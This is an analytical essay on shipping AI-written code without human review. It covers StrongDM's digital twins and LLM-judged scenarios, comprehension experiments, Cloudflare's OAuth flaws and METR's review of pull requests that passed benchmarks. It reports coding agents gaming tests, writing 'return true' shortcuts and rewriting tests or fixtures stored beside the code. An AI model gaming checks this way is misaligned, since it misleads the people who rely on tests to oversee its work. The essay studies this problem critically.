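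In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) describes visiting the team that October. The software he saw managed people's permissions across a set of connected services. When a receptionist joins the dental practice, software of this kind might give her access to the calendar and the right Slack channels, then remove it when she leaves. It needs a working integration with each service. The choice of product struck Willison because security software is the last place he would expect to find unreviewed code from a language model. Neither he nor McCarthy says whether customers were already using the software.

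McCarthy also thinks a team's process has room for improvement if the team has spent less than $1,000 per engineer on model usage that day. Willison puts this benchmark at $20,000 a month per engineer and says the method would interest him much less at that price. That is about $240,000 a year, enough in most places to pay another engineer to read the code. At Nango's reported price, $1,000 would buy about 10,000 operations, though StrongDM presumably spends much of its money on testing, so the two prices don't cover the same work. The benchmark measures only spending, so a wasteful process would easily meet it.

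### Building an imitation of Slack

StrongDM's agents built working imitations, which the company calls digital twins, of six services: Slack, the task tracker Jira, the login service Okta, and Google's Docs, Drive and Sheets. Unlike a fixture, which can only replay a saved reply, an imitation keeps track of what has happened. If a program creates a user in the imitation of Okta and then requests a list of users, the list should include that user.

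As Willison understood it, the team gave a coding agent a service's full public API documentation and had it write a program that answers the same requests. The agent could then add simple web pages to complete the simulation. Taylor later said he also checked the program against the service's most popular client libraries, or SDKs, aiming for 100% compatibility. For example, if a reply from the Slack imitation lacks a field that Slack's library needs, the library will probably fail.

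According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the team also compares each imitation with the live service until it stops finding differences in behaviour.

The imitations let the team run thousands of trials an hour without reaching rate limits, setting off abuse detection or paying for API calls. The team can also rehearse failures that would be dangerous or impossible to cause on the real service. In *Software factories and the agentic moment*, a Hacker News discussion of McCarthy's essay, one commenter who builds similar imitations said they are also useful because, although Stripe has a full test environment, most companies that sell business software offer a poor one or none.

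### Scenarios and a satisfaction score

The team's first experiments without handwritten code made little progress until it added tests. The agents then began to take shortcuts such as `return true`, which makes a function report success without doing any work. McCarthy concluded that when a test is stored beside the code, an agent can too easily rewrite it or write code that passes it trivially. Nango had the same problem with agents altering fixtures.

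StrongDM replaced many of these tests with scenarios, which describe something a user would do from beginning to end. The team often keeps them outside the codebase, where the coding agents can't see them. For the dental practice, a scenario might have a new receptionist ask for calendar access, receive it and add an appointment. Willison's screenshot of the imitation Slack shows a stream of simulated new employees introducing themselves before they need access to other systems.

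A language model can then judge each run. Some of StrongDM's software contains language models, so the same scenario may turn out differently each time, and a single pass or fail would show little. The team therefore calculates "satisfaction", the fraction of runs that would probably satisfy the user. If the team ran 200 scenarios five times each and the judge approved 970 of the 1,000 runs, satisfaction would be 97%.

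McCarthy doesn't give a score at which the team releases software. A fraction also has the same weakness as Stripe's averages, because it doesn't show which runs failed. A team could tolerate thirty failures that caused various small inconveniences, but not thirty failures to remove a former employee's access.

### Five claims behind the rule

The argument for releasing code without reading it seems to depend on five claims.

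1. Agents that keep working on a program now improve it more than they damage it.
2. Realistic scenarios reveal the faults that matter.
3. The agents can't pass the scenarios by cheating.
4. A language model can tell whether a run would satisfy a user.
5. The imitations behave like the real services.

If all five are true, a high satisfaction score is a good reason to release the software, and reading the code would mostly add delay.

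McCarthy dates the improvement in agents to October 2024, when Anthropic released a revised Claude 3.5. He publishes no measurements, but his claim is easier to believe of today's much stronger models. The other four claims matter more, because even a strong agent needs to find out what is wrong before it can fix it.

Scenarios are good at revealing faults that a user would notice. If the new receptionist can't open the calendar, the run fails. But if the software also gives her access to the payroll, she may be satisfied, and the judge will flag this only if somebody included the payroll in the scenario. For a product that controls access, the worst faults are often ones that no user would complain about. A Hacker News commenter made a similar point about SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form. Testers don't usually try this unless someone who understands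 the code tells them to.

Hiding the scenarios makes cheating harder, but how much harder depends on what the agents learn from a failure. In Microsoft's experiment, agents that could see only which tests had failed often passed them without building the library properly. McCarthy compares his scenarios to a holdout set, data that machine-learning researchers keep back to test a finished model. A holdout set becomes a less reliable test if developers keep adjusting the model until it scores well on that set. StrongDM's agents repeat their work until it passes, and McCarthy doesn't say whether the team keeps other scenarios whose results the agents never receive.

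The judge may also make the same mistakes as the coding agent. *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, a February 2026 article from Stanford Law School, calls this kind of testing circular because the same kind of technology writes the code and decides whether it works. Human testers are valuable largely because they bring different assumptions. Using models from different companies might help, but those models have learned from much of the same public text.

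### When the code and the imitation share a mistake

The claim about the imitations is the most important for an API integration. Suppose the dental practice uses a login service whose documentation says, "Deactivating a user ends their access." One agent reads this while writing the integration, another reads it while building the imitation, and both take it to mean that access ends immediately. But the live service refuses only new logins, and continues to accept access tokens it has already issued until they expire.

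A hidden scenario covers a receptionist, Sam, who loses her job at 17:00 and mustn't be able to open the patient list afterwards.

| Time | Event | Imitation | Live service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Sam logs in | Issues a token that lasts 12 hours | Issues a token that lasts 12 hours |
| 17:00 | The software deactivates Sam's account | 200 | 200 |
| 17:05 | Sam tries to log in again | 401 | 401 |
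| 17:10 | Sam requests the patient list with her morning token | 401 | 200, with the list |

The judge correctly passes the scenario, because Sam couldn't open the list in the imitation. On the live service, she could download it until 21:00. A correct integration would send a second request to cancel Sam's tokens, but no failure prompts the agent to add one. Running the scenario ten thousand times wouldn't help, since every run would use the same imitation. Another commenter on Hacker News said the problem had been "just pushed back a layer".

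The two agents won't always make the same mistake. If the agent building the imitation had found a fuller explanation on another page, the imitation would have accepted Sam's old token, the scenario would have failed, and the coding agent would have had to correct the integration. Imitations can catch any misreading that only one agent makes. They are least useful where the documentation is misleading, particularly if the same model builds both the imitation and the integration.

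Client libraries help with a different kind of mistake, such as a wrong field name in the documentation, as in *τ^τ-Bench*. A provider's own library would probably expect the real name, so an imitation copied from the documentation would fail when the team tested it with the library. But a library mostly records how to write requests and read replies. Sam's deactivation request and the 200 reply are the same in both columns of the table, so the library would work with either. Some providers generate their libraries from the OpenAPI specification, and those libraries can repeat its errors.

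### What comparison with the live service covers

StrongDM's comparison with the live service answers this objection because it can expose the agents' misreading. If someone deactivates a test user in both places and then tries the user's old token, the live service returns the list and the imitation returns a 401. The team can correct the imitation and run the scenario again. The scenario then fails, and the coding agent has to fix the integration.

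But someone has to try the old token after deactivation. StrongDM stops when it finds no more differences, and the differences it finds depend on which requests it tests. An agent that assumes deactivation ends all access might compare only new logins, find that they match, and never test an old token. StrongDM doesn't say who chooses the requests or how many it compares. Records of what customers' systems do would be a better source of requests than the documentation, because they include sequences of events that no agent generated.

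Some differences are also hard to check for, because the team can't safely cause the most dangerous failures on the real service to see whether the imitation reproduces them accurately. For example, the team's agents can make the imitation of Okta fail halfway through removing 500 users. Unless the team has seen the real Okta fail this way, it can only guess whether Okta would leave its records in the same state.

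Testing without rate limits can also hide failures. An integration that sends 1,000 requests a minute may pass every scenario and then have requests refused by the live service. The team could build the limits into its imitation, but it would have to switch them on for at least some runs.

A comparison can also go out of date. Like an old fixture, an imitation built before the calendar service switched to UTC would still give local time, and the integration would keep passing. On Hacker News, the commenter who builds imitations asked how StrongDM handles API changes and whether it checks its imitations against live replies. *Digital Twin Universe* answers the second question but doesn't say how often the team repeats the comparison. In navan.dev's *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026), Chauhan lists an imitation's gradual drift from the real service as one way the method can fail.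 Running a small set of scenarios every day on real test accounts would catch some of this drift.

### Tests that agents write for their own code

Teams usually test against a mock, a small piece of code that returns whatever reply its author chose, rather than build an imitation of a service like Slack. An agent that has a field's name wrong can put the same wrong name in both its code and its mock, and the test will pass. This can happen with only one agent and accurate documentation.

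Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, looked at how often agents do this. They examined more than 1.2 million commits (saved changes to code) from 2025, in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects whose files showed signs of coding agents. Among the commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added a mock or something similar, compared with 26% of the others.

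The gap is smaller within individual projects. In projects with at least 50 commits by agents, the median shares were 36% for agents and 28% for everyone else. In projects with 10 to 49, they were 27% and 24%, a difference Hora and Robbes consider negligible. Some of the projects had also asked for mocks. Home Assistant, which makes software for controlling household devices, tells agents to mock external APIs with realistic data.

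Hora and Robbes also looked for fakes, which are simplified but working versions of the real thing, like StrongDM's imitations. Agents had added at least one in 32% of the projects, and other contributors had in 57%. The other contributors generally made more test commits and so had more opportunities to add one, which weakens the comparison. The search also relied on names, so it would count a variable called `fakeSlack` but miss a complete imitation called `SlackServer`.

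The study found that agents add mocks somewhat more often, which is a reason for reviewers to check where a mock's replies came from. It didn't measure whether the agents' tests missed more faults.

*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, September 2026) gives more direct evidence about tests that agents derive from documentation. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 rebuild ten standard Linux programs from their manuals. Agents turned each manual into a checklist and a set of tests, then wrote the program, and fresh agents audited the result. The researchers added public tests where they existed, but the agents couldn't run the original program or read its code.

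The program `less` displays long text files one screen at a time. The agents' version passed 1,217 of its 1,221 tests and had been through four audits when the researchers found that it accepted and stored eleven options but never used them. Some of the tests had checked only that it accepted an option.

The agents did worse on `make`, which builds software from source code. Their version passed all the tests they had written and more than 20 audits, but at first it could build little more than a simple C program. The researchers discovered this by using it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages. Adding the missing features took about another week.

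Most of these faults were omissions hidden by weak tests, so they don't show how often a coding agent and a testing agent misread the same sentence. In one case, an auditing agent did misread the manual for `grep`, a text-search program. It decided that the program should reject a negative limit on the number of matching lines, although the manual says that a negative number means no limit. An agent made the change, but the next auditing agent reread the manual and reversed it. Having a fresh agent reread the same page can therefore help catch such mistakes.

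It can't help with something the manual leaves out. The manual for `tnftp`, a file transfer program, doesn't mention character encoding, so a tester working from it would have no reason to type an accented letter at the program's prompt. The original program accepts accented letters there, but the agents' version silently discards them.

When the manual was ambiguous, a researcher could run the original program and decide which behaviour to follow. This resembles StrongDM's comparison with the live service, except that in the study a person decided what to compare. Building the Linux kernel was an even better check because it used software written by people who had never seen the agents' checklist. For an integration, the equivalent would be replaying a real customer's requests, with personal details removed, through a test account.

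The study also has a result that favors StrongDM. Shafique and colleagues fed random input to the original programs and the agents' versions and counted distinct crashes and hangs. They found 19 in the originals, which people had maintained for years, and only five in the agents' versions. But random input can't reveal an option that does nothing, and the agents' versions sometimes had fewer failures because they did less. The version of `tnftp` that discards accented letters, for example, avoids a crash in the code that handles them.

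These were also familiar programs that the model may have encountered in training, and an experienced person directed the work. Shafique and colleagues conclude that reliable results require careful human supervision. StrongDM's rule forbids only one form of supervision, reading the code, so the study doesn't directly test that rule. It does show that a program can barely work despite nearly perfect scores and repeated audits.

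### Who answers for the code

The Stanford Law School article raises a separate objection about accountability, which applies even if StrongDM's software works well. Existing law tends to assume that somebody looked at the work. If an access product fails because of a subtle error in code that nobody read, responsibility might lie with the engineers who designed the process, the company that supplied the model or the company that sold the product.

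According to the article, disclosure is also likely to be a problem. A company could truthfully tell a customer that agents wrote the software, that other agents tested it on imitations of the customer's services, and that it scored well enough. The customer couldn't do much with this information, since no industry standard defines an adequate satisfaction score and auditors have no established way to examine such tests. The contract would probably contain the same disclaimers as one for software that people had written and reviewed. The article suggests that a confident company could instead offer a warranty based on its scores or on how closely its imitations match the real services. It says nobody has done so, partly because insurers would have no way to price the risk.

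The article overstates parts of this. It claims no human wrote the test that approved the code, but it also says people choose the scenarios. StrongDM says in its blog post on the method that people define what the system should do and which situations it must handle. A customer would also still have a contract with the company that sold the product, whoever or whatever wrote the code.

Releasing unreviewed code leaves less evidence of how a fault got through. Reviewers also miss faults, but ordinary review leaves a record of who approved a change. In Sam's case, an investigator would find a passing scenario, a satisfactory score and an imitation that nobody had compared in the right way, and would struggle to say who should have noticed. StrongDM could reduce this problem without reading any code by naming someone to approve the scenarios and the comparisons before each release, with the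 power to refuse. That would be human review of the software's behaviour, which the two rules don't prohibit.

### Results since February 2026

McCarthy's essay contains no defect counts, security incidents or satisfaction scores. In its blog post, StrongDM claims that validation has replaced code review but gives no results either. One Hacker News commenter complained about the lack of measurements and asked for something as simple as the number of times a model had departed from its specification. Another, a former StrongDM customer, said the rule was reason enough never to recommend the product again, but was objecting to the method and did not report a fault.

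Outsiders can inspect some of the team's other work. The team published about 32,000 lines of code for CXDB, which stores the histories of agents' conversations. It also released Attractor, the coding agent behind the process, as three specification files with no code. Readers have to get their own agent to write the program from those files. Neither release shows how well the permissions software works.

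StrongDM had agreed to a sale before McCarthy published the essay. Delinea (2026), which also sells access-control software, announced the purchase in January and completed it on 5 March. It described its plans for StrongDM's products but didn't mention the method McCarthy's team had developed. It has told existing customers that their systems work as they did before. These statements don't show whether Delinea releases unreviewed code.

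Later in March, Yubico (2026), which makes physical security keys, announced a joint product with Delinea for companies whose agents build software. It is supposed to prove that a verified person authorised what an agent did. This would help establish who was responsible, but a person can authorise an action without checking it. Someone could still use a security key to approve the release of the integration that leaves Sam with the patient list.

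PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?* reports that Dex Horthy, who runs the software company HumanLayer, attracted a large audience with a series arguing that such systems can't work at scale, however well their builders design the harness.

Chauhan still supports the method, but in May he described a less absolute version than McCarthy's rules. He prefers to let routine changes go through automatically and have risky ones wait for a person. He also wants each change to come with evidence that the fault existed before the repair and was gone afterwards, plus a note of anything still uncertain. He says people are "still on the hook for what ships". For software that controls access, risky changes would sensibly include almost any change that affects who can open what, including a change to the code that deactivates Sam.

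## What people stop understanding: an experiment with an unfamiliar library

If StrongDM's permissions software fails and the company's agents can't repair it, the engineer who takes over will be reading the code for the first time. How serious this is depends on how well people understand code a model wrote for them and how much of it they need to understand.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment on the closely related question of how well programmers learn an unfamiliar library when a model helps them use it. Shen did the work as an Anthropic fellow, and Tamkin is on the company's staff. Anthropic sells a coding agent, so the result does not help its marketing.

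### Two tasks and a quiz

The 52 participants came from a crowd-work platform and earned $150 each. All had more than a year's experience with Python, used it at least weekly and had tried AI coding assistants. Anthropic describes them as mostly junior, though 29 reported at least seven years of coding.

None of the participants had used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming, which lets a program do other work while it waits for, say, a reply from an API. In the first task, they wrote a timer that printed a line every second while other functions ran. In the second, they wrote a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. They received a short explanation of the ideas involved and had 35 minutes for both tasks. Half, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write a complete, correct answer to either task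 if asked.

All participants then took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions, worth 27 points, covered debugging, reading code and the concepts behind Trio. Participants had known the quiz was coming, but had been told to work as fast as they could.

The group with the assistant averaged about 50%, and the group without it scored 15 to 17 percentage points higher, a gap that would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.01). I give a range because the published figures are inconsistent. Shen and Tamkin describe the difference as 17%, but 4.15 points out of 27 is 15.4%. Anthropic's summary gives the average for the group without the assistant as 67% in the text and about 65% in the chart.

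People with the assistant took about 23 minutes on average and people without it took about 25, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a group this size. The averages may understate the assistant's effect on speed, because four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with it finished.

The gap was widest on debugging and narrowest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without the assistant made more mistakes and had to work out the causes themselves, which seems likely. The debugging result is worrying for anyone responsible for an integration, since finding out why it has stopped working is a large part of the job.

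### How people used the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users into six patterns.

| What the person did | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on the assistant to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
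| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had the assistant write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked about concepts did about as well as those without an assistant and finished slightly faster. People who relied on the assistant for debugging had the worst scores and the slowest times. They were in effect running a repair loop by hand, giving the model each error and applying each correction.

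These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working. Someone who was already lost may have been more likely to keep pasting in errors, in which case the confusion caused the habit. Engineer's Codex, a newsletter, calls the scores in the table "statistically meaningless" and notes that the best one rests on two people. It also objects that the quiz favoured the control group by leaving out code writing, where AI helps most. But debugging and reading are the right skills to test for supervising code that a model has written.

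Goedecke's *How does AI impact skill formation?* makes a better objection to the finding about speed. About half of the people with the assistant spent most of their time retyping its code. Goedecke calculates that, excluding them, people with the assistant were 25% faster than people without it. Those who retyped the code learned no more than those who pasted it. Goedecke accepts the main result, that people learn much less when they hand a whole task to a model, but considers it obvious.

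The experiment also differs from building integrations with agents. The assistant answered questions in a chat window and made no changes itself. The tasks were short and the quiz followed within minutes, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gap would have grown or closed after a month. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to have a larger effect because people would spend even less time working out what to ask, but their data can't confirm this.

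### Do people understand the code an agent wrote for them?

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested an actual agent and asked participants about their own programs instead of a library. They gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses with a five-by-five board and two moves per turn. The students didn't know they would be asked questions afterwards.

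One randomly assigned group used an agent that edited the project's files, showed each change for approval and summarised what it had done. The other group used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt everything themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1.

Each student then answered 12 questions that another model had written about the code the student had just submitted. Some tested memory, for example by having students pick which of two equivalent snippets was in their program. For others, students saw a snippet and had to say what it was for, or what the page would do if the snippet changed. In a final practical test, the students had 20 minutes to add a new way of winning, coloured symbols and a reset button. This time everybody had only the chatbot.

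The agent's users built better pages in less time but did much worse on the questions, by more than 0.8 of a standard deviation. This gap was slightly larger than in the Trio experiment. In the practical test they did a little better than the chatbot group, apparently because they started from better code. When the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version, the chatbot group did better.

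The agent's users did worse on three of the four kinds of question, but not on questions about what would happen if a snippet changed. This weakens the result, because predicting the effect of a change is close to what a person repairing an integration needs to do. Forgetting which functions a program contains matters less, since anyone can open the file and look.

People who approved changes more carefully tended to understand more. The seven who at some point accepted changes file by file averaged 78%, compared with 62% for the six who sometimes let changes through by typing another prompt. The careful reviewers also knew more about web programming beforehand, which probably explains part of the difference. Even the careful reviewers scored below the chatbot group's average. A working page was also weak evidence that its author understood it, because beginners using the agent submitted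 pages as good as those of more skilled students but understood them less well.

The participants were students working on one small page with an older model, and each sent the agent about six prompts. Someone who gives an agent a single instruction and a test account, as Nango does, has even less contact with the code.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, also used a chat assistant, but unlike the other two experiments, theirs included code the participants had never seen. The 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short program by hand, produced another with the assistant, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs and asked the participants to find them.

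| Code | Errors found | Estimated time per error |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Produced with the assistant | 80% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

The assistant saved about ten minutes of programming, and searching its code for errors took only half a minute longer than searching hand-written code. For a program this small, using the assistant is well worthwhile, provided the extra missed errors don't matter. The larger drop is between code that people had at least requested, pasted in and tested, and code they had never seen.

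### Sound code that nobody can explain

Programmers have long used the term technical debt for design choices that save time now but make software harder to change later. Storey (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, distinguishes it from cognitive debt, which is a loss of understanding among the people responsible for the software. Cognitive debt can build up even when an agent's code is clear and well organised.

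Storey borrows from the computer scientist Peter Naur, who argued that a program includes both its source code and its developers' theory of what it does, how it carries out their intentions and how it can change. In one of Storey's courses, a team of students building a product got stuck after seven or eight weeks because every small change broke something else. They blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, nobody could say why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together.

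Suppose the dental practice's integration repeats the same time-zone conversion in nine places. That is technical debt, and an agent could tidy it up in an afternoon. Now suppose the conversion is in one well-named function, but it adds ten minutes to every Thursday appointment and nobody remembers why. Tidying the code won't recover the reason, and an agent might even remove the ten minutes as an obvious mistake when a dentist had asked for them.

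Cognitive debt is a plausible idea, but the evidence that it is a problem in companies is mostly testimony. Storey reports in *Cognitive debt* that practitioners responded to her posts by saying they faced it, but people who recognise a problem are more likely to write in about it. Researchers also use the term for different things, including a decline in a person's own skills. Oertel and colleagues define an individual's cognitive debt as too little understanding to perform a specific task. This refinement is useful because the same gap in understanding can be harmless until a task requires the missing knowledge.

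### A failure at two in the morning

In this invented case, Amira is the only developer at a dental practice. In March, an agent wrote the integration that copies appointments from the online calendar into the booking program every night. The integration passed its tests, and Amira never opened the code. To save time, the integration requests only what has changed since the previous night, using a bookmark that the calendar service issues after each run.

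One night in October, the calendar service cancels all its bookmarks during maintenance. At 02:00 the integration sends its bookmark, receives the error 410 Gone and stops. An alert wakes Amira. The booking program will text the day's reminders at 07:00, and some of them will be wrong if it doesn't have the night's changes by then.

She gives the error to her coding agent, which reads the integration's four files. Within a minute, it correctly explains that the old bookmark is useless and that if she deletes it, the integration will clear its copies and fetch every appointment again. She deletes it and starts the run. Every request returns a success code, and by 02:20 the calendar and the booking program match.

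But the booking program treats the 1,800 copied appointments as new bookings and texts each patient in the middle of the night to confirm.

Amira had avoided this in March. Before the first full copy, the agent had suggested switching off confirmation texts in the booking program's settings, and she had done so, then switched them back on afterwards. The suggestion was in a chat she later closed, and the code contains no trace of it because the setting is in the booking program.

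The code worked as designed and the agent's diagnosis was right, but Amira had forgotten that a full copy sends everybody a text message. That fact was part of what Naur calls the theory of the program, and she could have read all four files that night without finding it. If she had remembered it, the repair would have taken five minutes.

### The case for not reading the code

Programmers already depend on a lot of code they have never read. An ordinary integration uses a library for sending requests, another for handling dates, and a programming language whose inner workings most of its users couldn't explain. Nobody thinks the dental practice should study these first, so it seems odd to demand that it study 200 lines that an agent wrote.

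The comparison holds for a connector that many companies use and somebody maintains. If a popular library breaks, other people will probably hit the same fault, and a maintainer who understands the code can fix it. Amira's integration has one user and no maintainer, so it's more like a program inherited from a colleague who has left.

A second argument is that understanding is now easy to recover, because an agent can explain a small connector in a minute or write a new one. The experiments partly support this. In the Trio study, the people who had the assistant write code and then questioned it had the highest scores, though there were only two of them. Rewriting also suits a function that only sends a message, and Nango already handles failed attempts this way.

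But an agent can only explain what it can read. The agent had no access to the closed chat or the booking program's settings, so its explanation was accurate but incomplete. A rewrite can fail for the same reason, by omitting the Thursday adjustment or changing behaviour that another system relies on. Integrations that keep a record of what they have already done, as most syncs must, are harder to replace. A person may also have to manage without the agent, for instance during an outage at the model provider.

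Goedecke argues that companies pay software engineers to deliver working software, so an engineer who refuses a large speed-up in order to learn more is doing the job worse. An engineer who learns less from each task may also learn as much overall by finishing more of them. For example, an engineer who learns 75% as much per task can make up the difference by finishing a third more tasks.

The Trio figures allow a rough check of this reasoning. The people who delegated everything scored 39%, about three fifths of the control group's average, so they would need to finish about 1.7 tasks for every one done by hand to learn as much. They took 19.5 minutes per session against the control group's 25, so they would have finished about 1.3. Today's agents may well be fast enough to close that gap. But quiz scores are a crude measure of learning, and Goedecke admits not knowing whether doing more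 tasks makes up for learning less from each. Even if it does, having learned a little about twenty other integrations wouldn't help Amira much when this one failed.

The most persuasive opposing view is that people only need to know how an integration behaves. Amira needed to know that a full copy texts every patient, and she could have known that without being able to name a single function. The owner of most small integrations would probably need to know only which data the code changes, what happens if it runs twice, what else reacts to those changes and how to switch it off.

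Watching software in ordinary use doesn't reveal important behaviour that is rare or invisible, such as the login token that still worked after StrongDM-style software had deactivated its owner. Somebody has to think of such cases, and reading the code or the documentation is one of the better ways to do so. For payments and access to patients' records, it's reasonable to also want a person who can explain the code.

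Storey suggests that teams might require at least one person to fully understand each AI-generated change before release. A team could do this for Amira's single integration, but nobody can review 200 integrations in 15 minutes. She also suggests recording the reason for each change, which takes much less work.

### Keeping the decisions with the code

Apollo, which makes software for GraphQL, has built a tool around such a record. GraphQL is a language that lets an application get data from several services with one request. To answer the request, Apollo's software needs a single description of the data, called a graph, and a connector for each API that supplies part of it. Walter's *Introducing GraphOS Factory* describes a set of instructions that a coding agent uses to build these connectors.

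The user supplies an OpenAPI specification or a link to the API's documentation. The agent creates a folder in Git, a system that keeps every past version of a project's files, then saves a copy of its sources there and lists the API's operations. The user chooses which operations to include.

The agent then asks the user whether applications should only read data through the connector or also change it, how the connector should treat personal information, what each field means to the business, and what to leave out. For the dental practice, it might ask whether a "cancelled" appointment includes one that the patient moved to another day. No specification would settle that, so an agent working alone would have to guess.

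After each change, the agent checks that the connector fits into the graph, tests it, and runs the whole graph against mock API responses. It contacts the real API only if the user provides a credential. Without one, the login goes untested, as with Membrane's connectors.

Besides the code, the folder contains the user's decisions, the saved sources, and what the agent discovered, such as a field that turned out to be optional or an endpoint that didn't behave as documented. The agent rereads the decisions before it changes anything, and a later run can use the saved sources to identify what the provider has altered. A colleague can continue the work from the folder months later, even with a different coding agent.

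This would protect the Thursday adjustment if somebody had recorded it along with the reason. It might not have helped Amira, because Walter's questions concern the connector's design and hers was about a setting in another program during the first run. Even if the agent had recorded the setting in its notes, she or an agent she was using would have had to check them before she deleted the bookmark.

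Walter reports that Apollo has tested the tool on AppWorld, a set of tasks for agents, and used it to connect more than 40 internal services. The tool is still a preview, and Walter gives no scores or failure counts. As Walter describes them, neither the test nor the internal use measured what users understood afterwards, so there is no evidence yet that the tool preserves understanding. Storey was also still looking for remedies in February 2026, and asked readers of a follow-up post for practices that worked in real teams.

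The Trio experiment gives some grounds for optimism, because people who kept thinking about the problem learned more, and answering design questions requires some thought. But if the agent proposes a sensible answer each time, a user in a hurry can agree to all of them, much as some of Balepur's students clicked "Accept All". The record would then contain decisions that nobody had really made, and a colleague reading it later couldn't tell. Researchers could test the approach by asking the owners of several connectors to diagnose a planted fault six months after release, giving only half the owners the recorded decisions.

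## What human review catches, what it misses and how much of it there is

Amira never opened the code of her integration, unlike the engineers at Cloudflare who reviewed a library called `workers-oauth-provider`. Cloudflare runs websites and programs for other companies on its own network. When it released the library in 2025, it said that Claude had written most of the code from the published OAuth standards and that engineers who knew those standards had reviewed it. The engineers still missed one of the most basic checks in OAuth.

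### The check missing from Cloudflare's login library

An ordinary integration uses OAuth to log in to somebody else's service. Cloudflare's library implements the other side of OAuth, for a company that wants to let outside programs log in to its own service. If the dental practice wanted to let a reminder app read its appointments, a server built with the library would handle the login in four steps.

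1. The app registers with the server, which gives it an identifier and records its return address, the web page where people go after approving access.
2. A receptionist clicks a link in the app that takes her to the server. The link contains the app's identifier and return address.
3. She approves, and the server sends her browser to the return address with a one-time code.
4. The app exchanges the code for an access token.

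Anybody can write a link like the one in step 2, so the server has to check that the app registered the return address in the link. The library didn't check this. An attacker could make a link with the reminder app's identifier and their own return address, then hide it in a web page. If the receptionist had already approved the app and the server didn't ask her again, opening that page would send her code to the attacker, who could exchange it for a token and read the appointments in her name. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-4143*, one of several public copies of the security advisory, describes the same danger of stolen credentials and impersonation.

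A server should compare the addresses at the start of the login and again when the app exchanges its code. The library made only the second comparison, by which time the code has already gone to the wrong place. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-4143* (2025) calls the omission a well-known, basic mistake. It also includes a note from the library's author, who says he knew about the requirement and thought about it a lot during the design, but forgot to make sure the check was in the code.

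The reviewers knew enough to spot the missing check. They probably overlooked it because reading code draws attention to the lines that are there. A short test could have caught the omission by sending a link with an unregistered return address and expecting a refusal.

GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Cloudflare/Workers-Oauth-Provider package* lists a second flaw, in a protection called PKCE. With PKCE, an app creates a secret at the start of the login and has to present it when exchanging the code, so a stolen code is useless without the secret. The library included this check, but an attacker could make the server skip it.

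The two flaws show that reviewers who know the standard can miss a basic fault, even in security code, where they have every reason to be careful. They don't show how often this happens, because an advisory records what reviewers missed but not what they caught before release. They also don't show that Claude is more likely than a person to forget the check, since the mistake became well known because people made it. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-4143* (2025), lists the discovery method as "UNKNOWN", so the case doesn't show whether another reader, a test or an outside researcher found the problem.

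### Passing the tests and passing review

It is easier to measure how often reviewers object to agents' code. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR had four maintainers of open-source projects review agents' pull requests (proposed code changes, which Zapier's staff call merge requests).

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent receives a description of the problem and the project's code, and its solution passes if the benchmark's tests pass. The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, and nearly all of the pull requests had passed the tests. METR mixed in 47 human-written solutions that the projects had merged, and didn't tell the maintainers which were which.

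The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions, so METR scores a 68% acceptance rate as 100%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore score 50%. On this adjusted scale, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' solutions that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, they accepted between a third and a half of those solutions.

The main reason for each rejection was that the solution didn't fix the problem, that it broke something else, or that the code was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's standards. The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than its predecessor, but reviewers criticized the quality of many of the additional solutions that passed. GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models. Style problems matter less for a small integration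 with one owner than for a library that other people will maintain for years. But some solutions that passed the tests didn't fix the problem, which makes them useless in either case.

METR points out that the comparison with people is uneven, because the agents had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas programmers normally revise their work in response to comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may well do better. The maintainers also approved only 68% of the changes that their own projects had once accepted. Competent reviewers can disagree about the same code, so a single approval or rejection is weaker evidence than it looks.

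Stricter tests give a rough idea of how much passing code is faulty rather than just untidy. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) finds that, across 39 agents, a strengthened version of the benchmark rejects 18.6% of the solutions that passed the original tests. The true share is probably lower, because some of the stricter tests check for details that the problem description never mentions.

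### Three times the code, half as many reviewers again

Human review depends on people having time to do it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for the AI tools and did not limit their use.

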